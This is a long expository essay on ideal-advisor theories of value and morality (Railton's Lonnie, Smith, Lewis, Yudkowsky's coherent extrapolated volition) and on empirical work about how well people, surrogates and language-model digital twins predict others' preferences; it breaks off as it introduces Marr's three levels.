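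Repetition can also weaken a desire without correcting anything. A man who pictured his own digestion at every meal might lose his desire for lunch, even though it wasn't based on a mistake. Brandt tried to keep his test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only if the therapy would actually weaken it, not if it might conceivably do so. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this is "no distinction at all", since the therapy hasn't happened in either case. That seems too harsh. A wine glass would break if dropped and a rubber ball wouldn't, even if nobody drops either, because of what they are made of. Facts about people's psychology could similarly determine which desires the therapy would weaken. But Brandt's test would still count the man's desire for lunch as irrational, because the therapy really would weaken it.

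A decade later, Smith, Lewis and Johnston each contributed a paper on definitions of this kind to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Lewis proposed that our values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave a cigarette desires it without valuing it. On his account, conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. "We" refers to the speaker and people like him, so a very different population might have different values.

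Michael Smith thought such definitions could solve a puzzle he called the moral problem. When I judge that an action is right, I seem to be expressing a belief, but I also seem to have some motive for doing it, even if other motives are stronger. Having a motive requires a desire, and a belief about how things are doesn't seem to guarantee one. If my belief is about what I would want under suitable conditions, it is less surprising that a desire tends to come with it. Smith allowed that despair or exhaustion can break the connection, but he regarded someone in that state as irrational to that extent.

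### Lonnie and his glass of milk

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear liquid would soon make him better and even ease his homesickness.

Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's actual condition, and he chooses clear liquids. Something is good for Lonnie, roughly, if Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want it.

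This makes Lonnie-Plus an ideal advisor, meaning an improved version of a person, whose wishes for the actual person define what is good for that person. Railton also uses the idea to explain why some people fare better than others. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but happens to want clear liquids. He drinks some and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both did what they wanted, but Tad did better because his wants were closer to what was good for him.

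Telling Lonnie to want whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself can give bad results, though it would be a simpler rule. Suppose Lonnie is wondering whether to ask a pharmacist what is wrong with him. Lonnie-Plus already knows, so he doesn't want to ask. If Lonnie copied him, he wouldn't ask the pharmacist, who could have told him to stop drinking milk. In a LessWrong post about ideal advisors, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. A fully informed version of this person would already know them and wouldn't look them up.

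Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name that Robert Shope introduced in 1978. We commit it when we define a fact about a person by what would be true if she were different, and overlook that the difference would change that fact. Lonnie has a reason to visit the pharmacist because he is ignorant, and making him omniscient would remove the reason.

Improvements other than knowledge also cause trouble. In a 1995 paper, Michael Smith discussed a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm, and he would walk over and shake hands. But in his current state he would probably hit his opponent if he walked over, so his calmer self would advise him to leave the court. For this reason, many theorists came to treat the ideal agent as a source of advice rather than an example to copy.

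Advice may not avoid the problem completely. Railton admits that Lonnie-Plus may be psychologically unable to set aside his own new desires when he thinks about what he would want in Lonnie's place. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. He doesn't think this is a reason to doubt that Lonnie has real interests, but it is a reason to be careful about claims to have measured them.

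On Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them because of those facts, and his wishes don't make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares this to uranium decay. If a sample has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed person will say so, but her judgement doesn't make the chance one in five. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of objections to these theories, describes a more typical view, on which the improved person's response constitutes the fact. As the philosopher David Enoch has argued, that makes it harder to say what the improvements are for.

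### Is it good for him, or is it right?

Firth's observer would probably agree with Lonnie-Plus about the milk. He knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, he can imagine how ill Lonnie feels, and nobody else is affected. But if there were only one bottle of water left and another traveller were much sicker, the observer would presumably want the sicker traveller to have it. Lonnie-Plus might still want Lonnie to drink it, unless Lonnie cares about strangers or would come to care about them once he knew more.

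The two accounts don't contradict each other here. Lonnie-Plus was supposed to tell us what is good for Lonnie, and the water would do him good even if he ought to give it away. Alex needs to know what one ought to do.

Railton's answer combines an ideal advisor with something like an ideal observer. In the version Muehlhauser gives in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, the best economic system is the one that a fully informed, instrumentally rational agent would approve of when asking how to produce the most non-moral good, counting everyone's interests equally. Each person's improved self determines what is good for that person. The impartial agent has a clear aim, unlike Firth's observer on the hospital committee, but the aim is controversial. Someone who thinks that parents should favour their own children, or that some acts are wrong however much good they do, would say Railton has built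 the wrong morality into his definition.

People might also accept the verdict and not care. Railton uses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can agree that his behaviour is unjust and add "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding anything. Philippa Foot made a similar point about etiquette. If you reply in the first person to a letter written in the third person, you break a rule of etiquette, but you needn't want to do better, and nobody would call you irrational. Railton accepts that moral facts can leave a rational person unmoved. Smith disagrees because he thinks our reasons for moral beliefs are also reasons to be motivated by them. If Railton is right, an empathic metaethicist could give Alex a correct answer and she could reasonably ignore it.

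### Two more ambitious versions

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith defined what a person has reason to do as what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. A fully rational person has every relevant true belief and no false ones. She also reasons well, which includes changing her desires so that they fit together better. For instance, if she wants to help famine victims in her own country but not those abroad, and can't find a difference that matters to her, she will have to revise one of these attitudes. Lonnie-Plus has to be good at getting what he wants, but he doesn't have to make his desires fit together. Smith also thought that fully rational people would all end up agreeing about what to do in any given circumstances, so it wouldn't matter whose desires we started with.

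In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where our extrapolated wishes agree, and it would extrapolate and interpret them as we wish it to.

Yudkowsky explained roughly how this could work for one person in a comment on the post about ideal advisors. An AI observes a man and builds a model that accurately predicts his decisions. The model predicts that he will drink the bleach. If the AI can separate the man's ultimate values from his beliefs, it can replace his beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. The model then predicts that he would choose water. Yudkowsky expected that getting coherent advice from a model of a real person would be hard, because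 real people's decision-making is so messy.

The definitions we now have differ in several ways at once:

| Proposal | Whose values it starts from | What it improves | What the improved mind does | Would the verdict shift if our values did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth, on morality | No particular person's | Factual knowledge, imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | Reacts | Only if normal human reactions changed |
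| Brandt (1979), on rational desire | The person's own | Exposure to available facts | Keeps or loses its desires | Yes |
| Railton, on a person's good | The person's own | Knowledge, imagination, skill in reaching goals | Advises | Yes |
| Lewis, on value | Those of the speaker and people like him | Imaginative acquaintance | Reacts, by desiring to desire | Yes, unless "we" means us as we actually are |
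| Smith (1994), on reasons | The person's own, though he expects everyone's to converge | True beliefs, coherence of desires | Advises | No, if everyone converges |
| Yudkowsky (2004), on what an AI should do | Humanity's | Knowledge, speed of thought, character | Guides the AI | Yes, if our values changed before the AI extrapolated them |

The last column matters more for what is right than for what is good for someone. If Lonnie's body changed so that milk cured dehydration, milk would be good for him, and nobody would object to a theory that implied this. But if a pill gave everyone a lasting taste for cruelty, it would be strange to say the pill had made cruelty right.

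Yudkowsky discussed this in 2008, in blog posts that tried to explain the word "should". The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarising Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means I would try to do X if I were fully informed, but Yudkowsky thought this left out something important. On his account, our values pick out a fixed standard, and "should" refers to that standard however we later change. People who took the pill would be aiming at something else, but cruelty would still be wrong.

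Lewis had considered a similar move, in which "value" refers to what we are actually disposed to value, but he thought it only made the worry harder to express and did not remove it. People who had taken the pill could fix the reference of "right" in the same way and truly say, in their language, that cruelty is right. This seems correct, but it isn't obviously a problem for us, because we can describe what they mean by the word and still oppose cruelty. However, fixing the reference can't show that we were lucky to start with the values we have.

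We also have to decide which moment's values to use. If "right" refers to whatever follows from Alex's values when she asks, the answer may depend on whether she asks before or after a bad day at work.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

Several of these definitions rely on someone who understands every life the person could lead. Rosati (1995) calls the accounts that Sidgwick suggested and Rawls, Brandt and Railton developed "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She notes that they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives, even if we can't use their standard when choosing. A woman deciding whether to become a nun or a trial lawyer can't fully try both. An advisor who fully understood both lives could apparently say which was better for her.

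Velleman objected to Brandt that even a single fact can move us differently depending on how we represent it. "Nine in ten patients survive this operation" and "one in ten patients dies" describe the same survival rate, but a patient may find the first encouraging and the second frightening. Telling the advisor to imagine everything vividly doesn't settle which version to imagine.

David Sobel raised more general objections in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise. The first is that there are too many advisors. Alex at twenty and Alex at sixty would probably still want different things even if each knew every fact. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh their preferences against each other.

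Sobel also argued that some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and that living one life can prevent someone from experiencing another without bias. This creates trouble for two ways in which an advisor might learn about all the lives:

- In the serial model, the advisor lives them one after another and remembers them all. But someone who remembers being a lawyer in a large city can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in a convent without having known anything else.
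- In the amnesia model, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Each life is then uncontaminated while it lasts. But suddenly remembering forty contented years in a convent, alongside forty years of arguing in court, might be very unlike having been contented there.

Sobel thought the amnesia process might also drive the advisor insane. We could insist that she stays sane, but a mind that could live through thousands of lives and remain calm about it might be too different from Alex's to speak for her. Even an advisor who survived the process might look back at Alex's ordinary life with the horror we might feel at the prospect of living with severe brain damage, and conclude that Alex would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping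 our capacity to value".

Rosati had two arguments of her own, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. To understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, her advisor must feel empathy for them. If the woman herself feels none, she may see no reason to care what this advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it merely because an imaginary version of her who loves it would. Loeb's two intuitions conflict here, because the extra knowledge that improves the advisor's view also weakens its connection with what motivates the woman.

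Rosati's second argument is that the idea of the advisor may be incoherent. Trying two flavours of ice cream hardly changes your taste, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which capacities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no stable personality left on which to base a preference.

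Norlin replied that Rosati had shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. He added that she was arguing against accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. We could require her to know only what she is capable of knowing. This would be enough for Lonnie, who only needs to learn about dehydration. But this weaker requirement makes a person's good depend on the limits of her understanding. If the tactless woman couldn't grasp how her friends feel, their hurt could have little influence on what her informed self wanted.

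Beaulieu (1997) defended full information differently, by counting a person's ideals among her motives. A tactless woman who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason of her own to listen to a more empathetic advisor. This is a good reply for someone with such an ideal, but it gives no reason to listen to a woman who is happy with herself as she is.

Railton had partly anticipated the worry that there may be no definite answer. We seem to know how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned the single fact that milk would make him sicker. Perhaps a long series of such small changes could take us all the way to Lonnie-Plus. Railton called it "a big 'if'" whether the order of the changes makes a difference. He allowed ties, where Lonnie-Plus finds several sets of wants equally good. Ties are much less troubling than disagreement among Sobel's advisors, who may each be quite sure the others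 are wrong.

The post by crazy88 and a co-author suggests a model based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. A computer simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of them form a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. This procedure can handle disagreement, and nobody has to live every life or recover from amnesia. It is less clear that it would stop the members from deciding that the original person would be better off dead. Members may also misjudge the lives they haven't lived.

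The two authors think that a parliament could tolerate some mistakes because its purpose is to help an AI find out what a person values. That reason doesn't apply to a definition of value. Their defence supports the discovery claim of empathic metaethics, that we can learn what Alex values by simulating her mind, since a fallible method can still teach us a lot. It gives less support to the extension claim, that her idealised self would endorse exactly the actions she ought to take, because a single wrong vote would be a counterexample. A defender of the extension claim could answer that "ought" is a little vague, like "tall", and that the votes are wrong only in borderline cases. But voting doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be confined to those cases.

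Choosing the parliament's members is also a problem. According to the post, if most of the lives Alex could lead would drive her mad, picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Someone other than the parliament would have to decide in advance which versions of Alex were fit to vote.

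## Can one mind learn another's values by simulating it?

A parliament of simulated Alexes can represent her only if the simulations are enough like her. People simulated one another long before computers existed, by imagining themselves in someone else's position. Philosophers disagree about how we understand each other when we do this, and several have tried to base ethics on it. Psychologists have measured how often such guesses about other people are right.

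### Applying a theory or using yourself

Suppose you want to predict what Alex will do if she finds a wallet with $200 in it. You probably know some general facts about people, such as that they tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and that honest people feel guilty about keeping lost property. You could apply these to Alex much as a forecaster applies what he knows about air pressure to tomorrow's weather. Philosophers call the view that we understand each other this way the "theory theory". Its supporters allow that we may use the theory without being able to state it, just as most English speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state.

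You could also imagine finding the wallet yourself, notice what you decide to do, and predict that Alex will do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates the modern form of this view, simulation theory, to 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper criticising the theory theory. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view further, pointed out that a simulator relies on a process instead of a theory. You can predict a decision without knowing how decisions work if you can make the decision yourself.

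Goldman borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people which traveller would be more upset, 96% chose the second. They probably imagined both situations and noticed which felt worse, since it seems unlikely that they all knew a psychological law about near misses. A theory theorist can reply that people might know such a law without realising it, which is hard to disprove.

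On Goldman's account, you would predict Alex's decision roughly like this:

1. Work out which of her beliefs and desires matter, and create pretend versions of them in yourself.
2. Feed them into your own decision-making, as if they were real.
3. Let it produce a decision, but don't act on it.
4. Attribute the decision to Alex.

Throughout the simulation, you have to keep out any of your own beliefs and desires that Alex doesn't share. Goldman called this "quarantine", and it can easily fail. If you know that the wallet is part of a television prank and Alex doesn't, you may expect her to be more suspicious than she has any reason to be.

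Heal came to defend a narrower claim, that simulation works where thoughts have rational connections that both thinkers can follow. Suppose Alex believes that her train is the 9:15 to Leeds and that all trains to Leeds leave from platform 4. You can predict that she will conclude that her train leaves from platform 4, because you can draw the same conclusion. You don't need a law about how people think about trains, only the assumption that Alex sees the connection too. Heal didn't think you could use simulation to predict how Alex will behave after three drinks, since imagining the drinks doesn't make you drunk.

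This limit helps simulation theory with a result that seems to count against it. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, workers who had chosen theirs wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Defenders of the theory theory pointed out that people who hear about this experiment don't expect the result. They argued that people would expect it if they were simulating the workers, because their own minds have the same quirk. On Heal's view, simulation doesn't cover the quirk, because choosing a ticket is no reason to think it is worth more.

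Differences in values are harder to adjust for than differences in train times. If Alex cares a lot about loyalty and you don't, she may think "he's my friend" is a good reason to keep quiet about a theft, while you can't see why it should count at all. You could give yourself a pretend desire to be loyal, but you would have to know that she has this desire and how strong it is. Goldman's method works from a person's desires to her decision, whereas the Empathic Metaethicist has to work back from Alex's judgements to whatever produced them.

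Goldman thought we could do this by trial and error, guessing at some mental states, simulating their effects, and checking whether the result matches what the person did. But the obvious source of guesses is the simulator's own desires. Simulation should therefore be most reliable when two people share most of their values. When they don't, the simulator may attribute his own values to Alex without noticing, because they seem natural to him.

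### What moral philosophers have done with it

Adam Smith put this kind of imagination at the centre of morality in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), a survey of research on how people predict each other's feelings, opens with a passage in which he wrote that we can form an idea of what others feel only "by conceiving what we ourselves should feel in the like situation". For Smith, if a man is furious about an insult, we imagine receiving it ourselves, and we regard his anger as appropriate if we would be about as angry. To judge our own conduct, we imagine how an impartial spectator, the forerunner of Firth's ideal observer, would respond to it.

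Smith described two ways of imagining ourselves in another person's place. He observed that someone who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, while a person watching him feels pity. The pity comes from imagining what it would be like to be in his condition and still be able to understand it, so it can't be a copy of the man's feelings. But when I grieve with you for the death of your only son, Smith wrote, I ask what I would suffer if I were you, not what I would suffer if I had a son who died. Somebody trying to help Alex has to decide which of these he is doing. If he puts himself in her situation but keeps his own character, he will learn what he would think is right there.

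R.M. Hare needed the more demanding kind. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he claimed that I can't fully know what your preferences are like for you unless I come to have equally strong preferences about what should happen to me if I were in your position, with your preferences. He also held that if I say I ought to do something to you, I must accept that someone ought to do it to me if our positions were reversed. Suppose I want to move your bicycle to make room for my car, and you would mildly prefer that I didn't. Once I fully represent your preference, I also mildly prefer that nobody move the bicycle if I were in your place. I can then weigh this preference against my wish to park, as I would any two wishes of my own. If my wish to park is stronger, I ought to move the bicycle. Hare thought that the same reasoning, applied to everybody affected, leads to utilitarianism.

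It isn't clear that understanding a preference gives you a matching one. You could know exactly how much you would enjoy humiliating people if you were a bully, and still hope that, in that case, others would stop you. Hare could reply that you haven't fully represented the bully's preference. But if the only sign of full representation is that you acquire the matching preference, no example could count against his claim.

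The economist John Harsanyi used what he called imaginative empathy to compare how much different people gain from things. In a 1977 paper, he considered whether he would get more from a new car than a friend would get from a new sailboat. He would have to ask how much he would enjoy the sailboat if he had his friend's skill and sailed as a regular hobby, not how much he would enjoy it in his own life. He assumed that, after we allow for differences in taste, education and so on, people's basic psychological reactions are the same. Without some assumption like this, he would have no reason to think his imagined enjoyment matched his friend's.

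Harsanyi then asked which arrangement for society you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. With n people whose utilities are U₁ to Uₙ, he argued, a rational chooser would maximise the average:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

If you misjudge someone's utility when you imagine being them, the average in this formula will be wrong too. Suppose one policy gives nine people a utility of 6 and a tenth person 0, for an average of 5.4, while another gives all ten people 5. You would choose the first policy. But if you had failed to imagine how miserable the tenth person would be, and his utility was really −10, the first policy's average would be only 4.4, and you would have chosen wrongly.

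Michael Slote gave empathy a role in the meaning of moral words. In *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), he began with Saul Kripke's idea that our experience of red fixes what "red" refers to, namely whatever property of objects normally causes that experience. Slote wrote that an empathic observer feels warmed when someone acts out of warm concern for another person, and feels a chill when someone acts coldly. He took the warmth to be approval and the chill to be disapproval. On this account, moral goodness is whatever normally causes the warmth, which he thought was the agent's empathic concern for others.

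The main objection is that this seems circular. Approving of an action apparently means judging it to be right, so we can't use approval to explain what "right" refers to. Slote replied that approval, in his sense, is a feeling we catch from the agent and doesn't include a moral judgement. A small child could presumably feel warmed by somebody's kindness before having any idea of right and wrong. This avoids the circle, but makes it less obvious that the feeling follows what is right. If the hospital committee gives the kidney to a rude stranger because he is next on the list, its decision could be right even though it may not warm anybody. Slote accepted that we empathise more with people who are near to us, and concluded that we have stronger obligations to them. Someone who thinks distance makes no moral difference would say that he reached the wrong conclusion by relying on empathy.

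Hare's and Harsanyi's theories both require us to be quite good at imagining other people's preferences. The experiments suggest that we are often bad at it, even with people we know well.

### Thirsty hikers and married couples

People do try to simulate each other. In a 2003 study that Van Boven and colleagues describe, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked participants to imagine the feelings of three hikers who went without food for several days in Alaska because of an encounter with a bear. When participants described how they did this, 79% said they had mentally changed places with the hikers.

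For another study in the same paper, the two psychologists approached people at a campus gym and offered them a bottle of water for completing a short survey. Some completed it just before at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise and others just after. They read about three hikers lost in the woods with no food or water, and said whether hunger or thirst would bother the hikers more. Thirst was the answer of 57% of those asked before exercise and 88% of those asked after. The share who expected thirst to bother them more than hunger was similarly higher after exercise, at 92% compared with 61%. Participants' own thirst seemed to affect their predictions about the hikers only through their predictions about themselves, as we would expect if they were using themselves as a model and failing to keep their own state out. The study doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since it didn't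 check the predictions against the experiences of real hikers. But both groups read about the same hikers, so at least one group was letting its own condition affect its answers.

O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012), whose study Van Boven and colleagues also summarise, found an exception with cold. They gave people a similar story about a politically active student who got lost on a winter hike. Participants standing outside in a Michigan winter were more likely than those indoors to say the cold would bother the student, but being cold made no difference to their answers if the student was on the other side of politics. These participants seem to have stopped using themselves as a model for someone they saw as unlike them, even though politics has very little to do with how cold a person feels. This might keep someone from attributing their own feelings to Alex, but it doesn't mean they would understand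 her any better.

Feeling that you understand someone is not good evidence that you do. Van Boven and colleagues mention research in which new mothers reported more empathy than pregnant women did for women who had just given birth, but were no better at identifying what those women were thinking.

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments testing whether imagining another person's point of view helps people understand that person. Participants judged emotions from faces, tried to spot lies and fake smiles, or predicted a partner's preferences. Some were told to imagine the other person's perspective, while others received no such instruction. In a separate survey, 68% of people expected the instruction to improve accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. In one experiment, participants who imagined their partner's perspective correctly predicted 6.00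 of 21 opinions on average, compared with 4.89 for the others, but the difference reversed when the researchers repeated the test.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Random guessing would get about three exactly right. Before predicting, some imagined their partner's perspective by spending five minutes writing about a day in the partner's life. Others spent five minutes asking for the partner's opinions on either all of the statements or half of them.

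| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many the predictor expected to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements | 7.43 or 6.35, depending on which half | 14.45 or 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

People unsurprisingly do better when they can ask for most of the answers. It is more worrying that those who used their imagination got about four right but thought they had got more than 13. Eyal and colleagues think imagination failed because it only rearranged what people already believed about their partner and gave them no new information. They also cite a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them. Spouses tend to be alike, so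 trying to be less self-centred moved them away from the right answer. This fits the idea that using yourself as a model works best with people who already share your values.

Alex can't tell us what she means by "right", but she could tell us what she thinks about particular cases. We would probably learn more from five minutes of asking her about them than from a long time imagining her life.

### When relatives have to decide

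When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a spouse or child, to choose what the patient would have chosen. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Patients said whether they would want certain treatments in hypothetical situations, such as an attempt to restart their heart if they had been in a coma for months after a stroke. Their surrogates separately predicted their answers, and were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those who were simply next of kin.

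According to the review, surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient weren't more accurate either. But the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review that found a median agreement of 71%, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. In a 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about his or her values. *I Wish I Knew*, a paper about older couples, cites research in which such conversations made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know, but no more accurate.

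Some of the errors look like failures of quarantine. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people thought they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It also suggested that a surrogate may understand what a partner wants and still choose differently because the two differ in their willingness to take risks.

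A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatments for a stroke, starting with whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that the patient would. Pairing these patients and surrogates at random would give about 95.1% agreement on average (0.975 × 0.975 for "yes" plus 0.025 × 0.025 for "no").

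Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. The surrogates knew that nearly everybody wants this drug, but knew very little about the patient they had come with. On a question about joining one kind of drug trial, where patients disagreed more, kappa was −0.02.

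A rule that ignores a patient's own values can predict their treatment choices as accurately as their family can. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, because surrogates did better on them than in the review as a whole.

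### Language models that answer as one person

Computers might predict a person's answers better than relatives do because they can take account of much more information about the person, and they have no thirst or other bodily states to bias their predictions. Researchers now build digital twins, which are language models instructed to answer questions as a particular person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other things, which took each person about two and a half hours. They gave most of the answers to a language model and asked it to predict the rest. The twins were 71.7% accurate. When the same people answered these questions again about two weeks later, their new answers matched their old ones with 81.7% accuracy.

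Twins look less impressive on unfamiliar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the same participants' answers with their twins' answers in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. It scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. This measure is generous, because random answers averaged 0.629. Full twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and political party, averaged 0.746, so the hundreds of further answers given to the full twins added almost nothing to the score.

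Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for twins built only from demographic facts, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. The full twins contained some information about individuals, but not much.

Longer conversations seem to help. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, beginning with the story of their life. Their early results, which other researchers often quote, were that simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The latest version of the paper uses a newer language model, Claude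 Opus 5.5, and includes several comparisons on the same survey, which covers things like politics, religion and family:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
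| A statistical program trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 72.6% |
| A language model trained on other participants' interviews and answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation with the most information closes about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's agreement with themselves. It also resembles the person more than it resembles a generic respondent, since its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. So a simulation can capture something about an individual if it has the right information. Selecting the parts relevant to each question also helps. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a program that searches someone's earlier answers for those parts. On purchasing decisions,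 this raised accuracy to 0.623, from 0.573 with the whole survey.

Park and colleagues had no such success predicting choices in games where participants could win real money by deciding how much to share with others or trust them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation built from interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. The one built from demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulations also came closer than people did to maximising their own earnings. The two-hour interviews about participants' lives had helped a lot in predicting their survey answers, but not in predicting how generous they would be. The researchers suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how those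 values affect what they do. An empathic metaethicist who found this gap in Alex would have to decide whether her words or her behaviour showed what she valued.

### The same answer for different reasons

These studies could all check predictions against something the person actually said or did. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that tests of digital twins mainly measure how well the twins predict such responses. Nobody can check a prediction of the verdict Alex would reach if she knew more and had longer to think, because we can't ask her under those conditions. We would have to trust the simulation because it had done well on ordinary questions, where people change about one in five of their own answers within two weeks.

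Doing well on ordinary questions doesn't require knowing anything about a person's values. The statistical program in Park's study matched the best interview simulation by learning which survey answers tend to go together. It might learn that people who attend church every week often oppose abortion, without representing why any of them do. The 1% rule for hospital patients uses no information about individuals.

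Some researchers try to represent a person's values separately. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) divides what is known about someone into their background, how they make decisions, and their preferences and priorities. This is closer to what empathic metaethics needs, because we could then change a twin's information while leaving its priorities alone. But a twin could predict well from all three parts together even if some of its listed priorities were really habits or mistaken beliefs. Like the model in Yudkowsky's bleach example, it would be accurate but no use as an adviser until someone separated the person's values from their errors.

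Imagine two women, Ruth and Helen, who both say they would refuse to be kept alive by a machine in a long coma. Ruth is afraid the cost would ruin her children. Helen thinks a life without awareness would be worth nothing to her. A good predictor will be right about both. Suppose the treatment would in fact be free, but neither woman knows this. If someone told them, Ruth might well change her mind, but Helen would not. Asking them about cases where money was no problem would reveal the difference. But somebody would first have to suspect that money mattered, and the predictor's perfect record would give them no reason to.

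## What would it take to decode the reasoning behind "ought"?

The Empathic Metaethicist promised Alex more than an accurate prediction of what she would say. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Muehlhauser admitted that nobody yet knew in detail how to keep this promise. One thing missing, he said, was a completed cognitive neuroscience.

Neuroscience alone wouldn't be enough. A complete record of Alex's brain would be an enormous list of cells and voltages, none of them labelled "belief" or "value". To get from this list to some advice, we would need at least five things:

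1. A description of her mind at a level where her reasoning shows up.
2. A rule for saying which of her physical states are beliefs, which are desires and which are norms, meaning standards that she thinks people should meet.
3. A way to find the process that her word "ought" reports.
4. An idealisation, to separate her mistakes from what she is really after.
5. A way to turn the result into an answer she can use.

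Two people have tried to write out a whole procedure in exact terms. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published his in 2012, and June Ku, who has a background in philosophy and programming, published hers in 2019. Both wanted to give a powerful AI a goal that would be good for people, so they had to say what makes it true that a person values something, which Alex also needs to know.

### Marr's three levels

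The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that we don't fully understand a device that processes information until we can describe it in three ways. One of his examples was a cash register.

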